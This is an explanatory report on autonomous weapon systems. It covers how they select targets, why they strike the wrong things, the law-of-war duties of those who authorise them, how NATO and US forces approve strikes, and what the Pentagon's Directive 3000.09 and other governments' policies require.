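# Who answers when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake: accuracy, accountability and human authorisation of lethal force

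## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as an error?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can itself identify, select and engage targets once a person has activated it. To engage a target is to apply force to it, usually by shooting at it or flying into it. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. More recently, armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence in targeting and to widen the range of things that autonomous weapons may attack. Some of these weapons will hit the wrong thing, possibly without any person having chosen to hit it.

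Suppose an army launches a weapon to destroy the enemy's supply trucks, and it destroys a truck carrying a family fleeing the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

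### How the weapon finds a target

Before launch, people give the weapon a "target profile", a general description of the things it should attack, such as their shape, heat pattern, radar signal, or speed and direction of travel. After launch, the weapon compares its sensor readings with the profile and strikes if the match is close enough. The commander in the example has therefore approved strikes on trucks of a certain shape, on a certain road, during a certain afternoon, but has not approved the strike on this particular truck and probably does not know that it exists. None of this requires AI, although AI allows much subtler profiles.

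The official definitions are close to one another. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the ICRC's wording is almost the same. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), adds "identify", a choice that states have argued over. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage", and the "or" would seem to include a weapon that only identifies targets by itself and leaves selecting and engaging them to its crew.

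### Neighbouring systems

The useful test is who or what picks the particular object that gets hit.

| System | What picks the particular target | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot, watching a video feed | Remotely operated |
| Drone with terminal guidance (Switchblade 600) | The operator; the drone can then follow the chosen target by itself | Semi-autonomous |
| Close-in ship defence gun (Phalanx) | The gun's radar and computer, while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
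| Loitering munition (Harpy) | The munition, by matching radar signals to a stored library | Autonomous |
| Mine | Whatever sets off the trigger | Autonomous for the ICRC; outside the US directive |
| Decision-support system (Maven) | A person, working from what the software proposes | Not a weapon |

A remotely piloted drone can be thousands of kilometres from its pilot without being autonomous. If the pilot sees the family's truck on a screen, mistakes it for an army truck and fires, that is an ordinary human error.

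Guided missiles and drones with terminal guidance are harder to classify, because they steer themselves. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator chose.

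A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. It may or may not be an autonomous weapon. An operator picks the target for the Switchblade 600, but a crew can launch the Harpy, which attacks radars, without knowing where any radar is.

Mines are the crudest case, since a pressure plate is a kind of target profile. At the other end, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and the US military is adopting, links sensor feeds and algorithms to the people who plan operations. Such software falls outside the definition as long as a person actually makes the decision to attack, and its errors affect the battlefield through that person's decisions.

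### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often describe these weapons by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon acts by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes after activation. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised class.

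One weapon can occupy all three positions with the same sensors, matching software and warhead. A setting determines whether a match leads to a request for approval, a strike unless someone cancels it, or a strike without human involvement. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, which would make them autonomous weapons. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop and makes the drones semi-autonomous. The chair of the GGE preferred to go by the hardware, telling delegates in September 2026 that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

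It is also hard to tell from the labels how much the human can do. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes Phalanx as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The ICRC describes close-in guns as supervised weapons whose users can cancel an attack. Both descriptions are fair, since a sailor can press a stop button but has perhaps a few seconds to see a reason to do so.

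### What goes wrong

The Pentagon calls this outcome an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Its directive lists many possible causes, from coding errors to decoys, and the ICRC adds several more. In the truck example, these causes fall into roughly six groups.

- A sensor fails. Dust or a damaged lens degrades the image, and the software matches a blur.
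- The sensor works but the software misclassifies what it has measured, because a civilian truck with a canvas cover really does look like an army truck from above.
- Conditions differ from the data on which engineers trained the software. If nearly all the covered trucks in the training images belonged to armies, the software may treat the cover as the mark of a soldier, and then meet a region where farmers use the same covers.
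- Systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Another drone passes on a doubtful detection as a confirmed one, say, and the weapon's software accepts it.
- The enemy deceives the weapon, by jamming or false signals, by hacking, or by making military trucks look civilian and civilian ones look military.
- A person supplies something wrong, such as the coordinates of the next valley or last month's target profile.

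Bias in training data is a form of the third problem and is more serious when the targets are people. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites the State of Palestine's 2023 warning to the GGE that a system may associate all men of military age with combatants.

A strike can also be wrong even when no component fails and the match is correct. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the case of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians before the weapon strikes. The bus still fits the target profile, but its legal status has changed, which no camera can detect. The problem is much smaller for a tank or a warship, because it is a military objective "by nature" and not merely by its current use. This is why the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons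 to such objects. The restriction would rule out using them against converted utility trucks.

Engineers also sort classification errors by direction. A *false positive* is a match on something that is not a lawful target, such as the family's truck. A *false negative* is a failure to match a lawful target, such as an army truck delivering ammunition. People choose the balance between the two when they set the confidence level a match must reach, because a stricter level spares more civilians but also lets more soldiers through.

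The share of strikes that are wrong depends as much on the proportion of military trucks on the road as on the quality of the software. In an invented example, 1,000 trucks cross the area in a day, 40 of them are military, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 38 military trucks and 48 civilian ones, so more than half of its strikes are wrong, although a test report could truthfully put its accuracy at 95%. If the army raises the threshold so that the software flags only 30 military trucks and about 10 civilian ones, about a quarter of the strikes are still wrong, and ten military trucks get through instead of two. No threshold eliminates both wrong strikes and missed military trucks. The Pentagon accepts this in its directive, where minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not "never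 engaging targets".

### The three duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, imposes three main duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, but it does not require them never to make mistakes.

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, meaning those not aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. For example, an army truck may be off limits while it is beside a crowded clinic. *Precautions* means taking feasible care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions,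 the main treaty on the subject, requires attackers to presume that an object that normally serves civilians is civilian if doubt remains.

Verification is the hardest duty to meet with a truck-hunting weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the duty applies to the specific object, not to its category. A commander may be certain that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

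### Malfunction, mistake and violation

After a bad strike, officials tend to call it a "mistake". *Mistakes in War* (2024) collects American examples, including a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that the Pentagon called a "tragic mistake". The word can cover three quite different things.

A technical malfunction occurs when a machine does not perform as its makers designed it to. A reasonable mistake occurs when a person believes something false on good grounds and has taken the care that the law requires. An attack is unlawful when somebody breaches one of the three duties. A strike can be both a malfunction and a violation, or neither. A misclassification need not be a malfunction, since software with a known error rate of 1% is working to specification when it misclassifies one truck in a hundred.

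In one version of the example, reconnaissance shows that only army traffic uses a closed road, and the weapon has passed realistic tests, but it kills a family that slipped through the cordon in a truck identical to the army's. The weapon has worked as designed, and quite possibly nobody has broken the law. If the deaths had instead resulted from a sensor cracking in flight, the cause would be a malfunction, but the legal answer would probably be the same. In another version, the weapon works perfectly, but the commander uses it over a road that the commander knows refugees are using. The ICRC treats this as an indiscriminate attack, because the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. It says the same of a user who does not know what else might trigger them. If the sensor had cracked on two earlier flights and the commander launched the weapon anyway, the malfunction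 would be part of the evidence against the commander.

When a person picks the target, the test for a reasonable mistake is fairly settled. Sari cites the appeals judgment in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, which asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. The test is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because no person held any belief about, for example, the particular truck it hit. The ICRC therefore moves the test back to the moment of activation, when the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify an object the weapon has not yet found. He argues that if the law reserved every such determination to humans, no autonomous weapon could comply with it, a conclusion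 the ICRC does not draw. He would let the machine do part of the verifying, provided that the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account for it afterwards. Sari's argument seems the more logical, but the two views differ less in practice than they appear to. On both, an investigator would want to know what the commander understood about the weapon and the traffic in the area before launching it.

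### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers often use these three words interchangeably, but the differences between them matter in deciding who should answer for the truck.

*Responsibility* is the broadest of the three terms. A person is responsible for the strike if it is fair to attribute it to something they did or failed to do. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision to a body that can impose consequences, such as a court martial or a parliamentary inquiry. *Liability* is a legal duty to bear a penalty or pay compensation. An engineer who ignored bad test results may be responsible for the family's deaths but never face a court or inquiry. The commander may have to explain the launch in full and then be cleared. The state may be liable to pay the relatives even if no individual was to blame.

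The phrase "accountability gap" is used just as loosely. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) uses it for the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility for war crimes to people who had little or no control over the weapon. The difficulty arises because a crime requires a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a wrongful act. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako uses the phrase more widely, for the difficulty of holding the programmer, the company, the commander or the state responsible for a faulty pattern-recognition algorithm. Philosophers mean something stronger by a *responsibility gap*, which is a case in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. If the engineer or the commander was to blame but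 the evidence was too weak to prove it, a court could fail to convict anyone over the truck even though there was no responsibility gap.

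## How does a person authorise a strike?

An investigator deciding who should answer for a bad strike will usually begin with the person who approved it. In a modern force, that person has often never seen the target and relies on the work of several other people. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and its American counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describe who does what in a cycle of six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment.

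Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at an army base from truck-mounted launchers, and the crews reload at a warehouse on the edge of a town.

### A planned strike on the warehouse

Before anyone in a NATO operation proposes striking the warehouse, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, approves the broad sets of targets the operation may attack, such as missile forces or military supplies. The staff then work through roughly these steps.

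| Step | Who | What that person vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Intelligence analysts | What the building is, where it is, what it does and why it matters to the enemy |
| Quality check | Intelligence staff, coordinated from a higher headquarters | The accuracy of the file |
| Positive identification | Analysts and sensor operators | Reasonable certainty that this building is a military objective |
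| Validation | The commander or a board | The target serves the plan, an attack would be lawful, and the sources are credible |
| Collateral damage estimate | A certified analyst | The probable harm to people and buildings nearby, for a given weapon and time |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer | The plan fits the law and the limits on the commander's authority |
| Approval | The holder of engagement authority | The strike should go ahead, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
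| Release | The crew | Nothing they can see makes the attack unlawful |
| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | What the weapon actually hit |

NATO's definition of positive identification covers both a target's function and its location. Analysts have not achieved it if they have the right coordinates but mistake a furniture store for a rocket depot, or if they correctly identify a depot but have the address of the building next door. The standard is "reasonable certainty", so whoever authorises the strike accepts some chance of error even if everyone has done their work properly.

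The collateral damage estimate is also an approximation. Analysts can often lower it by changing the weapon or the time of the attack, for example to an hour when the street is empty. NATO uses the American method, an earlier version of which appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). NATO says the method should "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander", who must still decide whether the expected harm is excessive even when it falls within the permitted level.

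Military lawyers can ask for more intelligence before advising, but the commander remains responsible for the decision. NATO also wants formal records of the decisions and the advice, which would let a later inquiry see who knew what.

One approval often covers many targets. The commander signs a prioritised list of them, which in NATO is a formal order to attack everything on it. American commanders can approve, reject or change the draft list. The crew that releases the weapon may be several levels below the commander who signed, but NATO doctrine does not let them rely on that approval alone. If they see a school bus unloading at the door of a target warehouse, they have to suspend or cancel the attack.

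### Who holds the authority

NATO calls the power to approve an attack "target engagement authority". A commander who holds it may delegate it down the chain of command if senior commanders allow it. How far down depends on the operation's targeting directive and its *rules of engagement*, the orders on when and how troops may use force. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but never looser.

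Expected civilian harm can send a strike decision up the chain of command. The Council sets a ceiling for the whole operation, and senior commanders give their subordinates lower ceilings. If the estimate for the warehouse is above the local commander's ceiling, the request goes to someone with a higher one. American forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" for this purpose, and Defense Daily describes such a value holding back field commanders who wanted to go ahead with an air strike. In the same article, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the values as a "forcing mechanism" that makes commanders discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

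Politically sensitive targets also require approval from a more senior commander. In NATO's sample table for urgent targets, the commander of one component, such as the air force, can approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile. The commander of the whole operation must approve an attack on a loaded Scud launcher, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe must approve an attack on a political leader. Member states can also veto the use of their own aircraft. A national representative may have to agree before that country's aircraft take part, and can refer the decision to their government.

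American rules are permissive by default. According to the Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, a commander can generally use any available weapon and reasonable force to accomplish the mission without asking first. Some weapons and tactics are off limits unless the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the head of one of the major US commands) approves their use. Lower commanders can add restrictions but cannot remove those from above. Under the standing rules that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, commanders at every level are responsible for writing rules that comply with the law and with their seniors' rules. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must report this up the chain, so a cautious mid-level commander can also cause authority to move up.

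### When there is less time

Suppose a drone crew spots one of the launchers in an orchard. It will probably leave within minutes, so a targeting cycle that takes days is too slow. In military doctrine, the quicker procedure is called *dynamic targeting*, and the American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" the launcher means to establish exactly where and what it is. The "target" step includes the legal check, the collateral damage estimate and the approval.

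The questions are the same as for the warehouse, but fewer people have time to answer them. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete every step itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Their remedy is to decide as much as possible beforehand, including what counts as an urgent target, who may approve an attack on it, and how much risk is tolerable. They accept that in a major war a commander may run a higher risk of killing civilians to quickly destroy a target such as a chemical weapon.

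Self-defence does not need approval from above. If the launcher's crew turns a machine gun on a passing patrol, the patrol can shoot back. American unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", whatever limits apply to the mission. People at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, and the Operational Law Handbook adds that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. Troops should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they do not have to. Their response should not exceed what is needed to end the threat decisively. A commander may, however, restrict when individual members of the unit defend themselves.

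In self-defence, soldiers fire because of what somebody is doing. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, they may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds or sickness. This difference matters for autonomous weapons because it is far easier to write a target profile for a rocket launcher than for hostile intent. An incoming rocket is an exception, because its flight path is very good evidence of an attack.

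### Three forms of sign-off

In the planned strike and the fast one, people find something and then decide whether to attack it. With an autonomous weapon, they can decide to attack before anything has been found. The example of the launchers can illustrate how much this changes what it means to sign off on a strike.

The simplest authorisation covers **one target**. The commander approves a missile strike on the launcher in the orchard. A live video shows the launcher, analysts have confirmed what and where it is, and the damage estimate includes a farmhouse that looks empty. The missile takes four minutes to arrive. In that time the launcher could drive away or the farmer could come home, but the operator is still watching and may be able to steer the missile into a field. The commander's approval rests on information about this particular launcher and farmhouse, which is four minutes old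 at impact.

A commander can also authorise strikes on **a class of targets within a set area and time**. Because the launchers keep escaping, the commander sends four loitering munitions to search a valley between two and four in the afternoon and strike any vehicle that matches the launcher's profile. The commander knows that a rocket unit is operating in the valley, how civilian traffic usually moves there, and how the munitions performed in tests, but not which vehicles they will hit, where, or who will be nearby. Before four o'clock, the rocket unit may withdraw, the police may divert refugees onto the valley road, or a well-drilling truck with a tall mast may arrive at a farm.

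Doctrine puts identification and the damage estimate before approval, but in the valley approval comes first and the munition identifies the target afterwards. An analyst also cannot estimate the harm around a launcher whose position nobody knows. The estimate would have to hold for every place in the valley where a launcher might stop, including the clinic's car park, or the commander would have to exclude the clinic and its surroundings from the search area.

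NATO's sample table is the closest the published doctrine comes to this kind of approval. For a loaded Scud launcher, it sets in advance the approving commander, the rules that apply, the permitted level of collateral damage and the identification required. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, the instruction is to "engage immediately with any available asset". But people still apply those conditions to each launcher they find, whereas in the valley the software does this.

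The remaining form is **activating a defensive system that fires by itself**. At the base, an officer switches on an automatic gun that shoots down rockets. The officer knows which part of the sky the gun covers, how its settings work and when friendly aircraft are due, but not when or whether it will fire. The gun may stay on for three weeks and then shoot within seconds of detecting something. By then, a helicopter carrying wounded soldiers may have taken a short cut through that part of the sky, or somebody may have changed the flight schedule without telling the gun's crew.

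The gun has the longest gap between approval and firing, but the valley seems the more worrying case. Very little that flies towards a base on a rocket's path is civilian, and a crew can keep the surrounding airspace clear and supervise the gun. Activating the gun also fits fairly comfortably within a unit's right of self-defence, although the officer exercises that right before any attack has begun.

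### Where Maven enters

The Maven Smart System has no fixed place in the targeting cycle, since forces can build it into any process of warfare, according to JURIST. Louis Mosley, who runs the British and European operations of its maker, Palantir, has called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran. Such software could help at nearly every step before weapon release. It could pick out a possible launcher in drone images, combine that detection with a radio intercept, and present the result to the person who approves strikes. NATO already keeps its target lists and files in a shared software system, but storing a file that an analyst wrote is a much smaller task than proposing the target.

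A person may lawfully approve a strike based on facts a machine supplied, because commanders have always had to rely on facts they cannot check themselves. NATO's definition of positive identification explicitly allows the use of electronic friend-or-foe signals and biometric devices. Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, quoted in JURIST, finds no rules of IHL that necessarily rule out "a degree of reliance on machines". Under NATO's standard, those who carry out an attack rely on the facts available to them and those they should reasonably have obtained.

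That last condition is demanding if taken seriously. Validation already includes judging whether the sources are credible. When the source is an image classifier, the commander needs somebody on the staff who can say, for example, how often it mistakes a drilling truck for a launcher in dry farmland.

Software also makes multiple approvals less reassuring than they look. If the analyst, the quality checker and the lawyer all work from the same detection, they can all pass on the same mistake, each believing that somebody else has checked it. NATO notes that identification may require data from several sensors or sources. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first, such as a scout who has seen the launcher rather than another report based on the same image.

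### The gap between approval and attack

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on cyber weapons, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) call the separation between authorisation and attack "temporal displacement". They warn that it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system specifically did, a warning that applies at least as well to the valley.

Armed forces already deal with delay between approval and strike, since the warehouse may sit on an approved list for days. They do this by having people check the target again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have crews confirm planned targets during execution and continue identification throughout the engagement. If sensors lose a moving target, the crew will probably have to fix its position again and may have to find it again. The munitions in the valley also check before they strike, but only against the profile. Unless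 somebody has designed them to, they will not detect that the vehicles on the road have started to look like a refugee column.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things the commander has not foreseen. In a hypothetical example, 30 civilian vehicles an hour cross the valley, and the software wrongly matches one in a hundred of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among the 60 civilian vehicles examined over two hours is about 45%. If the commander doubles both the traffic covered and the time, the munitions examine 240 vehicles, and the chance rises to about 91% at the same error rate.

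A narrower target type can lower the error rate. For example, a launcher with its rails raised to fire looks much less like a farm truck than a launcher under a tarpaulin does. However, munitions restricted to this target type will not attack launchers that are travelling or hiding, as most are for most of the day.

A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a fault that repeats itself, such as a profile that matches every drilling truck in the district, but it does not make any single strike more accurate. If the munitions must stop after each strike until somebody has looked at the result, the commander loses some speed but finds out about the fault after one drilling truck has been hit instead of four.

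The chair of the GGE included several such controls in an April 2026 summary, according to JURIST. It calls on states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter, make sure that people can deactivate them in time, and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission parameters. The last control supports the others, because a two-hour limit has little effect if the software can extend it.

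There is less agreement about the power to abort. Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University surveyed the proposals, which range from an ability to cancel or suspend attacks to direct human control "at all times". Elliot Winter, the Newcastle University law lecturer who wrote the JURIST commentary, prefers stricter control. Constant control would close most of the gap, but each munition in the valley operation would again need individual approval, an operator and a working radio link. The commander chose autonomous munitions because the launchers disappear too quickly for individual approval.

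A more modest arrangement would let one operator recall all four munitions when refugees appear on the road. This works only if somebody is watching the road and the recall signal gets through. The commander could set the munitions to abandon their attacks whenever they lose the link, but then the enemy could protect its launchers by jamming the link.

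## What do national rules require before a weapon may select targets?

The commander can send four loitering munitions into a valley only because somebody earlier allowed the army to have them. In the United States, that decision is governed by DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, but as of early December the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

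The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to stay in the loop, though people often describe it that way. A commander can arguably exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the target profile, without ever seeing a target. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. The vagueness also makes it hard for an investigator to show that an officer used too little judgment, because the directive doesn't define how much is appropriate.

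The 2023 revision did not change this. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group to help officials through the process, but set no major new limits on developing such weapons. People may believe there is a ban because nobody has reported the US military fielding a fully autonomous offensive weapon. According to Just Security, the directive is most naturally read to mean that the military does not currently authorise any, though the Pentagon has never directly said so. Even if that is right, the current directive would let senior officials approve one.

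### Two approvals

An army that wants the valley munitions needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding.

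At the first decision, the officials may have little to review except a design and some plans. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the munition's method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything else in the valley. They also check that the munition will stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review, and plans for realistic testing must exist.

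Before the officials approve the munition for fielding, tests must have covered what an enemy might do to fool it and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour discovered later. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can understand, and the lawyers must have finished their review. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. A prototype needs this approval too if a unit will use it in operations, but a weapon in an exercise or experiment does not.

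It is unclear how often the review process has been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 directive. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps any approvals were secret.

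### Which weapons skip the review

Many weapons never reach the three officials. The table applies the exemptions to the weapons from the earlier examples and a few neighbours.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at the launcher in the orchard | No | A person selected the target |
| Loitering munitions searching the valley | Yes, twice | They select targets themselves |
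| Automatic gun shooting down rockets over a base | No | A supervised weapon defending a base against objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people near the fence | Yes, twice | The exemption covers only objects |
| Automatic jammer that disables drones | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | No | Not a weapon, so outside the directive |

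Cyber weapons are also outside it. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern them. The exclusion of targeting software seems more important, because a system like Maven can influence thousands of strikes without any version going through this review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. A drone that could attack by itself is exempt from the senior review if an operator selects the targets in all its intended modes. Anduril's Altius might qualify. Procurement officials have to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption without specific approval. Even if every strike hits a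 tank, a unit breaks Pentagon policy if it responds to enemy jamming by letting its drones strike without an operator's permission and doesn't have that approval.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for weapons that do need it, if any of the senior reviewing officials asks for a waiver in a case of "urgent military need". The waiver covers the two senior approvals and the criteria for them, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

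### Testing, and who does it

The testing duties also apply to exempt weapons, so the army must test the gun at the base as rigorously as the munitions. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the software changes after the first operational tests, they must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature.

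The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and assigns the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, since the harm from a given error rate depends on how much traffic the weapon encounters. But without one, two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test report and both comply with the directive.

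The rules for testing look demanding, but it is doubtful whether the Pentagon has enough staff to enforce them for a large number of new weapons. Weapons that use AI must be consistent with its strategy for responsible AI, but an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, found that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office of its director of operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves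 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### What the person who authorises use must do

The directive covers the commander in much less detail than the weapon. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, any applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The heads of the major commands must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification and training. If testers certified the valley munitions for open country, a commander who sends them over a town breaks the policy even if nothing goes wrong.

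The directive also includes an ethical principle that personnel remain responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI, which covers engineers and procurement officials as well as commanders. But the directive sets no penalty and does not specify who must investigate a bad strike or which of these people should answer for it. It probably contributes to accountability mainly through records, since officials who follow it will leave test reports, training certificates and signed approvals for an investigator to examine.

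### Legal review, and software that changes afterwards

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons as a matter of policy, and its directive requires a legal review when a military service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

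Each state reviews its own weapons, and the Protocol does not require it to publish the results. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre have carried out these reviews. In the United States, the service or agency that wants the weapon is responsible for the review, and the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on weapons that need senior approval.

The reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon by its nature causes needless suffering or is indiscriminate. Whether a rifle is indiscriminate depends mostly on how accurately it shoots, because the soldier chooses the target. The valley munitions partly choose their own targets, so the lawyers also need to know the software's error rates in different terrain. They may then approve the munitions only for certain conditions, such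 as open country with little traffic. A commander who ignored those conditions would find it hard to call the resulting deaths a reasonable mistake.

Suppose the munitions destroy a drilling truck in their first week. Engineers retrain the software overnight on thousands of pictures of drilling trucks, and it stops confusing them with launchers. But retraining can change how the software classifies everything else, and it may now strike mobile cranes, which it ignored when the lawyers approved it.

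Testing the new version properly takes time. If the munitions pass 300 independent trials without an error, the testers can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided that the trials resemble real operations. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they need about 3,000 trials without an error. Strictly speaking, they should start again after each retraining. In practice they would rerun a selection of old tests, many in simulation, which may miss whatever has got worse.

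The Pentagon cannot avoid this problem by freezing the software, because then it would be stuck with the munitions that hit drilling trucks. The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram AI weapons with new data. It requires testing after every change, but a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. It does not define "substantially". The overnight fix would probably be tested but not get a senior review, although it looks like a "modification" that needs a new legal review. If a weapon kept learning in flight, the lawyers would have no fixed version to review.

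Delay also carries risks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). His memo keeps legal reviews and requires the services to send completed ones to the General Counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser. There is good reason to count the harm done by drones that nobody shot down. But an official with doubts about a weapon now has a reason to keep quiet, unless the paperwork records the risk of a wrong engagement just as prominently.

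### What other governments have published

Britain's public policy is the closest to the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, does not rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The valley operation could therefore be acceptable under British policy too, depending on the limits.

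China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive, but it set out its position in papers for the United Nations talks in Geneva. In 2018 and 2022 it described the weapons it objects to by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The 2022 paper treats other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control. This sounds stricter than the American policy but may forbid very little, since few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A manufacturer could take a weapon outside the description by adding a reliable off switch.

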